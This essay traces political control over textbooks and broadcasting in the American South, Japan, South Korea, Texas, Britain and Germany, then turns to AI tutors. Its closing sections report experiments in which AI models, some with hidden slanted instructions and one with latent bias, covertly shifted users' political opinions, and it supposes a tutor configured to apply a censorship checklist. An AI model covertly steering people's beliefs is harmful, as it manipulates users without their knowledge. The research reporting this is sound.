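The United Daughters of the Confederacy (UDC) is an association of women descended from people who served the slaveholding South in the American Civil War. It promoted the "Lost Cause", a version of history in which the South fought for states' rights rather than slavery, and slaves were happy. In North Carolina, its members at first had to lobby each school system separately. By 1906 a new state commission chose most textbooks, so the UDC had only one body to persuade. Facing South's *TWISTED SOURCES* (2019) reports that the governor promised to appoint only Lost Cause loyalists to the commission. By 1916 the UDC was telling the commission which textbooks it approved and rejected.

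In 1919 Mildred Lewis Rutherford, a former UDC historian, turned the campaign's aims into a checklist, *A measuring rod to test text books, and reference books*. She told textbook committees to reject any book that said the South fought to keep its slaves, called slaveholders cruel or described the war as a rebellion. She also told them to refuse books whose publishers only promised to remove such passages. A committee of Confederate veterans asked Southern libraries to put "Unjust to the South" on the title page of any book that failed the test. Someone who knew little history could quickly apply most of these rules. The Library of Virginia says the rules set the standard for history textbooks across the South for decades.

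North Carolina's textbook commission approved David Muzzey's *American History* in early 1920, although the book named slavery as the cause of the Civil War. The state's head of education offered to have passages edited, but the United Daughters of the Confederacy (UDC) wanted the book banned. The UDC wrote letters, fed stories to newspapers and lobbied the state board until the commission let Muzzey's contract lapse in 1922. The education head privately blamed competing publishers for stirring up the dispute. Publishers often kept two versions of a book, a softened one for the South and another for everyone else.

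The UDC lost influence from the 1930s, but its version of history stayed in schools. Virginia commissioned its own Lost Cause textbooks and introduced them in 1956 and 1957, while its politicians were resisting school desegregation. In Fairfax Connection's *Rewriting Virginia History (Again)*, a former trainee teacher recalls refusing, along with many other teachers, to use them in 1965. By then the civil rights movement had made the books an embarrassment, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Who Controls the Past*. The state dropped them in 1972, though some pupils reportedly still had them in the late 1970s.

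Mississippi's five white textbook raters refused to recommend a rival textbook, *Conflict and Change*, while the two Black raters recommended it. Its editors, James Loewen and Charles Sallis, sued, along with teachers, parents and pupils. In 1980 Judge Smith found that the raters had no justifiable reason to reject the book and that its treatment of race had counted against it. He also found that the legislature had designed the procedure so that the governor and the head of education could control textbooks without answering to anyone. He ruled that this violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

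By then, the pupils who were in ninth grade when the raters voted had left school. The state had bought more than 33,000 copies of the approved rival, while *Conflict and Change* had sold a few thousand in all. The ruling let districts choose *Conflict and Change*, but 21 of Mississippi's 153 districts planned to use it, 11 of them only as a supplement.

### Japan's screening and Ienaga's lawsuits

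In Japan, the pressure on textbooks has come mainly from the education ministry (MEXT). Around 1900, some publishers bribed their way onto local lists. According to the ministry's own history, *The Implementation of a Textbook Authorization System*, the scandal in 1902 gave the government an opportunity to take over the main primary school textbooks from private publishers, starting in 1904.

Since 1948, private publishers in Japan have written textbooks and the education ministry (MEXT) has screened them. MEXT's *Procedures up to the Use of Textbooks* explains that an advisory council examines each book and the minister decides whether to approve it based on the council's report. Several books usually pass for each subject. Local boards then choose books for public elementary and junior high schools, while high schools choose their own, according to *Japan's Textbook Screening and History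 Textbook Controversies*.

Saburo Ienaga, a historian in Tokyo, fought the screening in court for 32 years. *Ienaga Textbook Screening Lawsuits, 1965-1997* lists the three suits he filed in 1965, 1967 and 1984. A district judge ruled in 1970 that the ministry had acted unconstitutionally in rejecting his book, but the Supreme Court sent that case back in 1982 and it lapsed without settling the question.

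The Supreme Court of Japan eventually upheld the screening system in its *Judgment upon the case concerning constitutionality of screening of textbooks* (1993). The judges reasoned that pupils can't yet criticise what they are taught and have little choice of school, so the state may require textbooks to be accurate, neutral and fair. They denied that screening was censorship, because an author could still sell a rejected textbook as an ordinary book, as Ienaga had done in 1959.

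The court did limit the minister's power, ruling that a decision is unlawful if it rests on a serious error about the state of scholarship. In 1983 the ministry had told Ienaga to delete a passage on Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that experimented on Chinese prisoners, saying that no reliable research on it had appeared. The judges noted in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) that many works on the unit were already in print. They found the order illegal and awarded him 400,000 yen, which The Independent put at £2,100. The American Historical Association (1997) counts this as the fourth passage on which Ienaga won. The others included his account of the Nanjing massacre.

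This limit protects established facts better than it protects the space they get. A ministry that can't order an author to delete an atrocity may still suggest giving it less space, and the court held that such suggestions are normally legal if the author is free to ignore them. But a publisher that will need approval again in a few years may not feel free to do so. The ministry revised its standards in January 2014 to require publishers to give the government's view enough weight, according to *The Abe Government and the 2014 Screening*. In March 2026 it passed 220 high school textbooks and failed four, *High School Textbooks to Take Up Various Aspects of Generative AI* reports. The low number of failures could mean that the books were good, or that publishers had learned to avoid material the ministry would reject.

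Passing the screening doesn't guarantee sales. In 2001 the ministry approved a nationalist history textbook whose backers wanted 10% of the market. The Japan Times' *most schools ignore disputed text* (2001) cites a campaign group's survey, which found that none of the country's 542 public school districts had adopted it. The book's share was below 0.1%, and most of that came from private schools and a few schools for disabled and chronically ill children. Four years later a new version reached 0.44%, or 16,300 pupils, according to The Japan Times' *teach our children well* (2005).

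The nationalists had to persuade hundreds of separate boards, each of which could pick another approved book. That protection may be weakening. Cave (2012) found that appointed boards had gained more say over which textbooks to use, and that publishers considered this when deciding how much to write about Japan's wartime aggression.

### South Korea's single history book

South Korea's government tried to end schools' choice of history textbook. In 2013 it approved a conservative textbook, but after protests almost no high school adopted it. In October 2015 President Park Geun-hye's government announced that one state-written textbook would replace all the approved history books in middle and high schools. It said the existing books leaned left. Park's father, the military ruler Park Chung-hee, had imposed a state history textbook in 1974, and critics expected the new one to flatter him.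 Historians at many universities refused to help write it.

The draft came out in November 2016, during a corruption scandal around President Park. Parliament impeached her in December. The ministry postponed the textbook and offered to let schools choose between it and a private one. Only one high school signed up to test it as a main textbook, and a court suspended the test after parents sued. Moon Jae-in won the presidential election in May 2017 and scrapped the textbook within days.

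The plan lasted 19 months, far less than the Southern textbooks did. But the scandal that brought Park down had little to do with textbooks, and without it schools would probably have started using the book in 2017. The historians' boycott discredited the project, but the government still found other authors.

### Texas

In Texas, an elected board sets the standards and approves textbooks. Mel and Norma Gabler, a couple from the small city of Longview, began checking the books line by line in 1961 and became the state's best-known textbook critics. They sent the board long lists of objections, which publishers had to answer. Until 1983 the rules let citizens criticise a book at a hearing but not defend it, so publishers mostly heard from people who wanted something removed. In 1974 the board ruled that textbooks must present evolution as only one of several explanations of human origins.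 It withdrew the rule in 1984, after the state's attorney general concluded it was unconstitutional.

In 1995 the legislature largely limited the board to rejecting books for factual errors, poor manufacture or failure to cover the standards. The conflict then moved to the standards, which tell publishers what to write. In 2010 a Republican majority listed states' rights ahead of slavery among the causes of the Civil War. Facing South reports that the new standards never mentioned Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the South. Don McLeroy, a leader of the conservative members, lost his party's primary that March but was still on the board when it voted in May. In 2018 the board revised the standards to give the expansion of slavery a central role in causing the war.

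A 2011 law let districts spend state money on books outside the board's list, but in 2023 lawmakers offered districts extra money for materials the board approves. Mower reports in *Social studies rewrite approved* that in September 2026 the board voted 8–4 for new high school social studies standards. Most of the hundreds of changes were uncontroversial, but pupils will have to study early Islam in terms of military campaigns, slavery and "harem slaves". The board didn't restore a deleted requirement to teach Muslim contributions to algebra and astronomy.

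At least three experts the board had appointed warned against the passage on early Islam, according to *Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies* (Edison, 2026). One said the passage didn't survive close historical scrutiny, and another said most nonreligious scholars consider its source unreliable. The board's majority approved it with minor changes. In Texas, expert reviewers can advise the board but can't stop it. The standards take effect in 2030, after two more board elections, so voters have some time to change them.

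### Whether Texas decided what other states read

Americans have long complained that Texas chooses textbooks for the whole country. The state has about 5.5 million of the country's roughly 50 million public school pupils, or 11%. California has slightly more, but its state board approves books only up to grade 8, while the Texas board also approves high school books. A publisher of high school history textbooks could therefore lose more from one vote in Texas than from a vote anywhere else. The publishers who turned down the Mississippi book seem to have made a similar calculation about the South.

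That explains why publishers might have listened to Texas, but not how often they changed the books that other states bought. The softened Southern editions of the 1920s suggest that, even in print, a publisher could satisfy a demanding buyer without giving everyone the same text.

More recent textbooks also count against the claim, because they show that Texas wasn't choosing what Californians read. In January 2020 Dana Goldstein of The New York Times compared eight American history textbooks used in Texas and California. Some were editions of the same book, with the same publisher and credited authors. The California edition of one McGraw-Hill book had a note beside the Second Amendment saying that court rulings have allowed some gun regulation, while the Texas edition had a blank space there.

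Small states are harder to judge, because a publisher might sell them the Texas edition, the California edition or a national one. Researchers would have to check whether specific changes that Texas demanded appeared in the copies sold in, say, Wyoming. The claim was probably partly true of high school books in the 1970s and 1980s, when separate editions cost more, and it is much less true now.

### The price of a separate edition

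A made-up example shows why the cost of an edition matters. Suppose a publisher makes $20 on each copy of a history textbook, before subtracting the cost of preparing the edition. A large state will buy 100,000 copies, but only if the book plays down a certain massacre. The other states would buy 300,000 copies of the full version but 280,000 of the softened one, because a few districts would notice the change and go to a competitor.

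| What the publisher sells | Copies sold | Profit before the cost of a second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Full version only | 300,000 | $6.0 million |
| Softened version only | 380,000 | $7.6 million |
| Softened version for the large state, full version for the rest | 400,000 | $8.0 million |

Selling both versions brings in $400,000 more than selling only the softened one. If preparing a second version costs more than that, the publisher earns the most by selling the softened version everywhere, so one state's demand also determines what the other states get. If it costs less, the publisher sells both, and each side gets the version it wants.

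The $400,000 threshold is the profit on the 20,000 sales that the softened version would lose. If the change were subtler and would lose only 1,000 sales, a second edition would be worth making only if it cost less than $20,000. So a change that other buyers hardly notice can spread even when separate editions are fairly cheap.

Making editions cheaper to prepare also gives smaller buyers more control. Suppose a district will buy only its own version of a textbook. If that version costs $400,000 to prepare, the district must order at least 20,000 copies to make this worthwhile for the publisher. If it costs $2,000, an order of 100 copies is enough, so a single school can have its own account of the massacre.

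For a few hours' wages, the provider of an AI tutor can change its operating instructions or replace an approved document. One ministry's demands for such changes therefore needn't affect pupils in other countries, but even a small ministry or a local school board can afford to make them. Someone could paste Rutherford's checklist into the instructions, and the tutor could apply it to every topic without a publisher having to rewrite a page.

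Training a model is still expensive, so providers have good reason to use one underlying model for many customers. A very large buyer, or a government that could shut a provider out of its market, might get the provider to change that model for everyone. As with the textbook, this is most likely when other customers wouldn't notice the change. They might object if the model denied a massacre, but perhaps not if it stopped mentioning one unless asked.

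People who fought a textbook could also point to a fixed text, which an AI tutor's private conversations don't provide. Loewen and Sallis could show a judge two printed books. Ienaga could sell his rejected textbook in shops, and Virginia's teachers knew what they were refusing to teach. In 2015 a Texas teenager sent his mother a photo of a page in a McGraw-Hill geography textbook that described enslaved Africans as "workers". She posted it online, and the company promised to correct the digital version at once and later offered schools stickers for their printed copies, or replacements.

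## Broadcasting monopolies and the rules that followed them

From 1922 to 1955 the BBC ran every radio and television station licensed for the British public. While a textbook reaches one age group in one subject, the BBC reached both adults and children, who had little else to tune in to. Its history is a good case for studying what a democracy gains and loses when so much of what people hear comes from one source under public control.

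### The BBC without rivals

Britain's broadcasting monopoly began as a convenience for officials. Coase (1950), in *British Broadcasting*, traced it to the Post Office, which licensed the sending and receiving of wireless signals under a 1904 law. When the Marconi Company tried broadcasting speech and music in 1920, the Post Office stopped it, apparently because the signals interfered with other stations. A year later an official explained that if Marconi got half an hour a week, half a dozen other firms would want the same. In 1922 radio manufacturers applied to broadcast because they needed programmes to sell sets. The Post Office avoided choosing between them by getting them to form one company, which became a public corporation in 1927, funded by a licence fee on radio sets.

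The idea that a monopoly was good for listeners came later, mostly from John Reith, who ran the BBC until 1938. Reith wrote in 1924 that few people know what they want and very few what they need. A broadcaster without competitors would not have to chase the biggest audience. It could put a lecture after the dance music, and send the same concert to a miner's cottage as to a house in Mayfair. He later credited "the brute force of monopoly" with making this policy possible.

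Restrictions on the BBC mainly deprived its listeners of arguments. Until 1928 the government barred it from broadcasting on political, religious or industrial controversies. During the General Strike of 1926, when few newspapers were printing, the prime minister spoke on the radio but the leader of the opposition could not. Reith, who ran the BBC, wanted to let him speak but gave way when the government objected. In the early 1930s Winston Churchill, who disagreed with his own party over self-government for India, had great trouble getting airtime to make his case. From 1944 the BBC wouldn't discuss any subject that Parliament was due to debate within a fortnight. These restrictions didn't require anyone to broadcast a falsehood, but they most affected views that party leaders found inconvenient.

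School broadcasts, which began in 1924, had a separate safeguard. From 1929, a council that included teachers and local education authorities advised on them. Its successor, set up in 1947, decided which series schools needed and for what ages, and sent officers into classrooms to see how the broadcasts were received. BBC staff made the programmes, and neither they nor the council could make a school or teacher use them.

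### Coase, Beveridge and commercial television

Coase wrote that he didn't aim to settle whether the BBC's monopoly was desirable, but he left its defenders with few good arguments. A shortage of wavelengths limits the number of stations but doesn't require one body to run them all. Licence money could be shared among several broadcasters. The remaining argument was Reith's, that someone should plan the nation's listening as a whole. Coase thought this was logical given its assumptions, but that accepting them meant adopting a totalitarian philosophy or something close to it.

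He also examined how the monopoly affected its competitors. Some companies relayed radio programmes to homes by wire, but the Post Office wouldn't let them make their own. Foreign stations were harder to stop. Reith kept Sundays for religion and serious programmes, and many listeners listened instead to Radio Luxembourg, which broadcast popular music and advertisements in English from the Continent.

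A government committee under William Beveridge began reviewing the BBC's monopoly in 1949. It met 62 times, according to The National Archives' *Broadcasting Committee (1949-1950)*, and all but one of its members signed a report in favour of keeping the monopoly. They feared that broadcasters competing for audiences would lower their standards. They also took the danger of concentrated power seriously and proposed many ways to make the BBC less monopolistic, but most of these came to nothing, according to Monoskop's *Beveridge Committee*.

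The public was less convinced. In a Gallup poll reported by Time, 52% called the monopoly a bad thing and 65% thought a competitor might improve the BBC. The Spectator (1951) considered a monopoly that took charge of moral and cultural standards doubly suspect, however well-intentioned.

Selwyn Lloyd, a Conservative MP, was the one member who refused to sign the majority report. In a short minority report, he rejected "compulsory uplift" and proposed licensing commercial broadcasters alongside the BBC. Campaigners rallied around his dissent and won over the Conservative government elected in 1951. Reith, speaking in the House of Lords, compared commercial broadcasting to smallpox and the Black Death. Commercial television began in London in September 1955, but the BBC kept its legal monopoly on radio until 1973.

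A public authority regulated the new service, ITV. It owned the transmitters, chose the companies and had to ensure that their news was accurate and impartial. Advertisers could buy time between programmes but couldn't sponsor them. Within two years, most viewers who could get both the BBC and ITV were spending most of their viewing time on ITV.

Political coverage opened up quickly. ITV's interviewers questioned ministers more sharply than the BBC's had, the fortnight rule collapsed, and in 1958 an ITV company covered a by-election campaign, which the BBC had avoided. ITV also started regular television for schools a few months before the BBC. Competition was probably not the only cause, since the Suez crisis of 1956 made the old restraint look absurd. Beveridge's fears had some basis, because ITV filled many evenings with quiz shows and westerns, and the next official committee criticised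 it severely for triviality. But that committee couldn't have brought the monopoly back, because its terms of reference guaranteed the future of both services, as *The Future of Sound Radio and Television in the UK* (1962) records.

### American Samoa's television schools

American Samoa, a United States territory in the Pacific, built its school lessons around broadcasts, which British schools used only as a supplement. Television arrived there on 4 October 1964, according to Hack Education (2015), and Time's *Growing Up in Samoa* reported that the whole school system had been turned over to it. Teachers in a central studio gave the main lessons, and classroom teachers prepared pupils for them and followed them up. Within two years, four out of five school-age children were spending between a quarter and a third of their class time watching a screen. That is about the same attention share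 as for the heavy AI tutor user in the example near the start, though the territory had only about 6,500 schoolchildren.

President Lyndon Johnson visited a school in American Samoa and announced that Samoan children were "learning twice as fast as they once did". Nobody could have known that, because the governor, Rex Lee, had been in such a hurry that hardly anyone tested the children beforehand. *ITV in American Samoa*, a review written after nine years, still found too little data for a proper evaluation. It reported some improvement in English, at a very high cost per pupil.

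A new governor began dismantling the system in 1967, and it gradually became an ordinary entertainment channel. Wilbur Schramm, an American communications scholar, and his colleagues later looked for effects on values by comparing teenagers in American Samoa with teenagers in neighbouring Western Samoa, only some of whom could receive American Samoa's television at home. They traced some differences to television, but none were dramatic. These differences concern home viewing, so they are weak evidence of the lessons' effects.

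Schramm's earlier favourable reports on Samoa had helped persuade Johnson to back school television elsewhere. El Salvador's government was among those that adopted it, using American money to introduce televised lessons at the end of the 1960s. The lessons were part of a wider reform that many teachers opposed. El Salvador now plans to put an AI tutor in every public school, its second attempt to modernise teaching with a new technology.

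### Channel One

Channel One reached far more pupils than Samoa's studio did, but for a smaller part of the day. Its founders, Chris Whittle and Ed Winter, offered American secondary schools a satellite dish, video recorders and a television for every classroom. In return, schools showed their pupils a daily 12-minute news programme that included two minutes of advertisements. Sawicky and Molnar (1998), in *The Hidden Costs Of Channel One*, report that schools usually had to show it in about 80% of classrooms on 90% of school days. The company owned the equipment and took it back from any school that dropped out.

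By its own count, the company reached 8.3 million pupils in 1998. Sawicky and Molnar estimated that the programme took up 3.6% of teaching time, worth about $158,000 a year at an average secondary school. The equipment was worth roughly $17,000.

Pupils learned a little from the news. In ASCD's *Channel One* (1993), Drew Tiene describes a 27-question quiz on two weeks of broadcasts, taken by 303 pupils who had watched them and 216 at schools without the programme. Viewers got 60% right and the others 52%, a difference of about two questions. The schools weren't assigned at random, and every other channel also covered the main story, the collapse of Soviet communism.

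The advertisements worked about as well as the news. Bradley Greenberg and a colleague compared viewers and non-viewers in matched Michigan high schools (Greenberg, *Response / Channel One*, ASCD, 1993). Viewers thought more highly of all five products they were asked to rate. They were on average 4 percentage points more likely to say they would buy an advertised brand, but no more likely to have bought one recently. They also scored higher on a materialism scale from 5 to 35, averaging 17.3 against 16.0 for non-viewers, though they may have been more materialistic to begin with. The evaluators in a three-year study that the company paid for were not allowed to look at the advertising.

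Teaching pupils about the medium helped somewhat. *Benefits and costs of Channel One in a middle school setting* (Austin, Chen, Pinkleton and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 240 pupils to watch the programme with or without a lesson on how media persuade. Pupils who had the lesson remembered more of the news and were more sceptical of advertisers. Pupils overall still remembered more advertisements than news stories, 3.5 a week against 2.7, according to Tonn (2006) in *Education Report Roundup*. Many also misunderstood their school's role in making the programme, which suggests that a company can benefit from a school's authority without asking the school for it.

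The programme had opponents on both left and right, including the largest teachers' union and the conservative Eagle Forum, and New York State banned it from its public schools. Even so, Education Week (2005) still counted 7.7 million pupils, and the programme stayed on air until May 2018. Cuban, in *Whatever Happened to Channel One?*, blames the advertisements for most of the hostility that wore it down. The offer of a free television had probably also become much less attractive by the time it ended.

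### More than one broadcaster

Britain remedied its broadcasting monopoly by adding a second broadcaster. This is a simple form of external pluralism, which means having several independent sources. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether a programme is balanced, and it makes the media more expensive to capture. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, the economist Andrea Prat explains that a government trying to bury a scandal has to compensate every outlet for giving up the story, because the last one free to publish would have the scoop to itself. The total compensation therefore rises with the number of owners.

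In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the security chief of Peru's President Alberto Fujimori, paid most of the country's television networks for friendly coverage and kept records of the payments. He didn't pay Canal N, a small cable news channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell within about two months. One independent channel with few subscribers was enough to undermine the coverage he had bought, once it had evidence that the other channels couldn't ignore.

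Prat also reports that top politicians stay in office for about five years on average in countries where newspaper readership is spread out, and for over ten where it is concentrated. This is weaker evidence, because leaders who try to hold on to power often close newspapers.

Competition between broadcasters fails to protect audiences when the owners all want the same thing, or when people don't switch between channels. A country can have fifty channels and still have millions of people who watch only one. In Prat's work with Patrick Kennedy, people with less money and less education tended to use fewer news sources, so a choice of broadcasters protects them least.

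### Germany's broadcasting councils

After 1945 the Allies set up public broadcasters outside the state in West Germany to keep a German government from controlling the radio again. Each broadcaster had a council of people from political parties, churches, trade unions, employers and other groups. The council chooses the broadcaster's director and checks that the output as a whole treats different views fairly, but it doesn't make programmes. This is called internal pluralism, meaning that the diversity has to exist inside one organisation.

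In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court made the arrangement a legal principle when it stopped a television company that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had founded under federal control. The court ruled that broadcasting must not fall into the hands of the state or of any single group in society. When private television arrived in the 1980s, the court allowed the new channels looser standards of balance as long as the public broadcasters continued to serve everyone.

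It is hard to say whether councils made German programmes fairer, since there is no similar country without them to compare, but they certainly gave the political parties influence over broadcasters. Council members formed "circles of friends", each close to one of the two main parties. In 2009 conservative politicians on the administrative council of ZDF, a national public broadcaster, blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, whom the director wanted to keep. Five years later the Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state, who had held about 44% of the seats on ZDF's main council, could hold at most a third of the seats on its supervisory bodies.

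The German councils had an independent court to correct them, though the correction took five years. In 2010, Hungary's parliament filled a new media council entirely with nominees of the governing party. This gave the party a convenient way to control broadcasters through a body meant to prevent one-party control.

### The Fairness Doctrine

The United States already had competing stations, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also required each of them to be balanced. Under the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, a station had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. It didn't have to give them equal time or put them in the same programme. The FCC rarely monitored broadcasts itself and mostly waited for complaints, which could eventually lead to a station losing its licence.

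The best evidence that the doctrine could work comes from cigarette advertising. In 1967 the FCC decided that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to carry antismoking messages. Stations ran far fewer of these messages than advertisements, but smoking per adult fell for the next three years. In 1971 Congress took cigarette advertisements off the air, most of the free antismoking messages disappeared with them, and smoking rose again for a time. Other influences on smokers were changing too, but the reversal is hard to explain if the messages had no effect.

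The FCC was much more timid about race. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, promoted segregation and kept civil rights leaders off the air. The FCC renewed its licence despite the complaints. Black viewers and a church had to go to court twice before the station lost its licence in 1969. The editors who fought the state's textbook raters a few years later also had to go to court.

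Broadcasters could also avoid trouble by not covering controversial subjects. A station that ran a programme on abortion might face a complaint and a lawyer's bill, which hardly ever happened to a station that ran nothing. In the doctrine's 38 years, the FCC found only one station in breach of the duty to cover an issue at all, a West Virginia radio station that had ignored strip mining. Politicians noticed how much a complaint could cost, and in the 1960s people working for the Democrats organised complaints against right-wing radio stations, hoping to make them more cautious.

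The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, partly because it had concluded that the rule discouraged controversial programmes. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa later found that the share of AM radio stations with a news or talk format rose from about 7% that year to about 28% in 1995. The end of the rule explains only part of this increase, because music was also moving to FM and satellites had made national talk shows cheap. Listeners heard more argument overall, but they heard both sides on the same station less often because many of the new shows gave only one side of every question.

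Requiring an AI tutor to present several views imposes the same kind of duty of balance that broadcasters have had, and the easiest way to comply may also be to say as little as possible. Britain's impartiality rules worked better after 1955, perhaps because a broadcaster that avoided a story risked having the other channel cover it.

### How large a share is too large

Germany also limits the influence of private television companies. A company may own any number of channels unless it acquires "dominant opinion power", which the law presumes if its channels together attract 30% of all viewing over a year. The presumption can also apply from 25% if the company is strong in a related market such as newspapers. A company over the limit can't buy more channels and must reduce its influence, for example by selling a channel or giving airtime to independent producers.

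The test is hard to apply when a company owns both newspapers and television channels, because there is no obvious way to convert readers into viewers. In 2006 the commission that applies the test, known as the KEK, considered whether Axel Springer, publisher of the tabloid *Bild*, could buy a television group with about 22% of viewing. It converted the influence of Springer's publications into an equivalent share of viewing, arrived at a total of over 40%, and objected to the deal. The courts eventually decided that the KEK shouldn't have objected, though the competition authority had separately blocked the deal.

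*Media Power* (Prat, 2018) avoids this problem by starting with people instead of media. It defines a source's attention share as an average over all voters, in which someone who uses three sources counts as a third for each. *Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) gives an example with three equal groups of voters. The first group uses only one television channel, the second splits its attention between another channel and a newspaper, and the third uses three other sources. Each source reaches a third of the voters, but the attention share is a third for the first channel and only a ninth for each of the last three sources.

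Prat defines a source's power by the worst election result it could bring about. Suppose honest reporting would give the better candidate a share *s* of the vote. A source with attention share *a* backs the rival, and wins over that fraction of the better candidate's voters. The better candidate is left with (1 − *a*) × *s*. The result is a draw when this equals one half, so *s* = 1 / (2(1 − *a*)). The lead that the source has wiped out is *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, which simplifies to:

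power = *a* / (1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 1

Kennedy and Prat found that the BBC had the largest attention share in the 36 countries they studied, at 34%. Its power is that share divided by the remaining share, 0.34 / 0.66, or about 0.52. This means that if the BBC abandoned impartiality and every voter believed it, it could erase a 52-point lead, turning a result of 76% to 24% into a draw.

Real voters are less gullible than the formula assumes, so it gives an upper limit. If only a fraction *v* of voters take the news at face value, *v* × *a* replaces *a*. Prat (2015) estimated that fraction at about 9% in a draft of *Media Power*, using research on how Fox News affected American elections.

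| Attention share | Largest lead wiped out if all voters are naive | If 9% are naive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points | 0.9 points |
| 34% (the BBC) | 52 points | 3.2 points |
| 50% | 100 points | 4.7 points |
| 100% (a monopoly) | 100 points | 9.9 points |

In the worst case, a source with half of everyone's attention is as powerful as a monopoly. If 9% of voters are naive, even a monopoly could overturn only fairly close elections, but many elections are close. The difference between the columns quantifies the sceptics' case, but it depends on an estimate for adults who chose to watch a cable channel, not for pupils.

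British regulators have used attention shares to judge a takeover. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's company 21st Century Fox tried to buy all of Sky, a broadcaster with its own news channel, while the Murdoch family also controlled *The Times* and *The Sun*. The European Commission cleared the deal because it saw no threat to competition. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority calculated that the Murdochs' share of the nation's attention to news would rise to about 10%, third behind the BBC and ITN, which makes ITV's news. The authority recommended allowing the purchase only if Fox sold off Sky News, and Fox never completed the purchase.

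The regulators tolerated an attention share more than three times as large at the BBC because its funding and governance oblige it to be impartial. Attention share measures how much damage a source could do, so the regulators also had to judge how likely its owner was to do it. Some people now want similar limits for AI companies. Prat's index would need changes first, because it measures only influence on votes, and an AI tutor may have the most influence on questions that elections don't settle.

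## Whether AI tutors change what people believe

An AI tutor could change pupils' opinions through what it emphasises, without telling them anything false. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* by having 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for six days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups for universities to teach the histories of people of colour.

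The researchers randomly gave each reader one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other three, which were all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they also gave it political opinions to adopt, based on survey data. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

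| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

The default version matters most here because nobody asked the model for a slant. Its readers ended up 0.10 points more liberal than Wikipedia's, the same average difference as if one in ten had moved a full point. Shu and colleagues attribute this to latent bias in the model. The experiment shows that two accurate accounts can leave readers with different opinions, but not which account was fairer, since Wikipedia may have its own slant.

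The result is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they couldn't distinguish the default version's effect from chance in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical check gave moderate evidence that there was no effect. The deliberately liberal version had a clearer effect, moving all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative version reliably moved only conservatives.

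The experiment covered only two events and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with better ones. GPT-4o also wrote liberal-leaning accounts of many similar events, but this doesn't show how those accounts affect readers. An effect of 0.14 SD is about as large as a typical effect of China's politics textbooks, though the Chinese students answered years after their lessons, while these readers answered right after reading.

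### Writing and talking with a slanted system

Pupils also use AI systems to help them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays, some of them in a program that suggested how to continue. In the first experiment, the suggestions favoured standardised testing in schools, the essay topic. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote unaided.

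Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who saw suggestions but accepted none. Reading the same arguments in a list before writing shifted opinions less. People may work out what they think partly from what they write, but the experiments weren't designed to test that explanation.

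For the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance. Opinions again moved towards the suggestions, while those of people who wrote unaided did not change. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither made any difference. A notice telling pupils that their tutor may be biased would therefore probably not protect them much.

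Conversations can have similar effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, from a chatbot with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. Four in five people began by asking what the topic was, as a pupil might. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative policies than those who talked to the neutral one, and the liberal chatbot made Republicans less favourable to those policies.

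The neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on policies that liberals usually support, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. This could be another sign of latent bias, or people may have liked the policies once they learned what they were.

In a second task, people divided a city's spare money among four services, talked to the chatbot and then revised their budgets. Democrats who got the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Recognising that the chatbot was biased didn't reduce its influence. People who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less, but Fisher and colleagues didn't randomise that knowledge, so something else may explain the difference.

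### How strong persuasion can get

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that was trying to persuade them. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the model. This suggests that an AI tutor could influence pupils who talk to it more than a textbook with the same slant would.

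Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than that.

Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems sent 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A tutor that gives short hints may therefore be less persuasive than one that writes long explanations.

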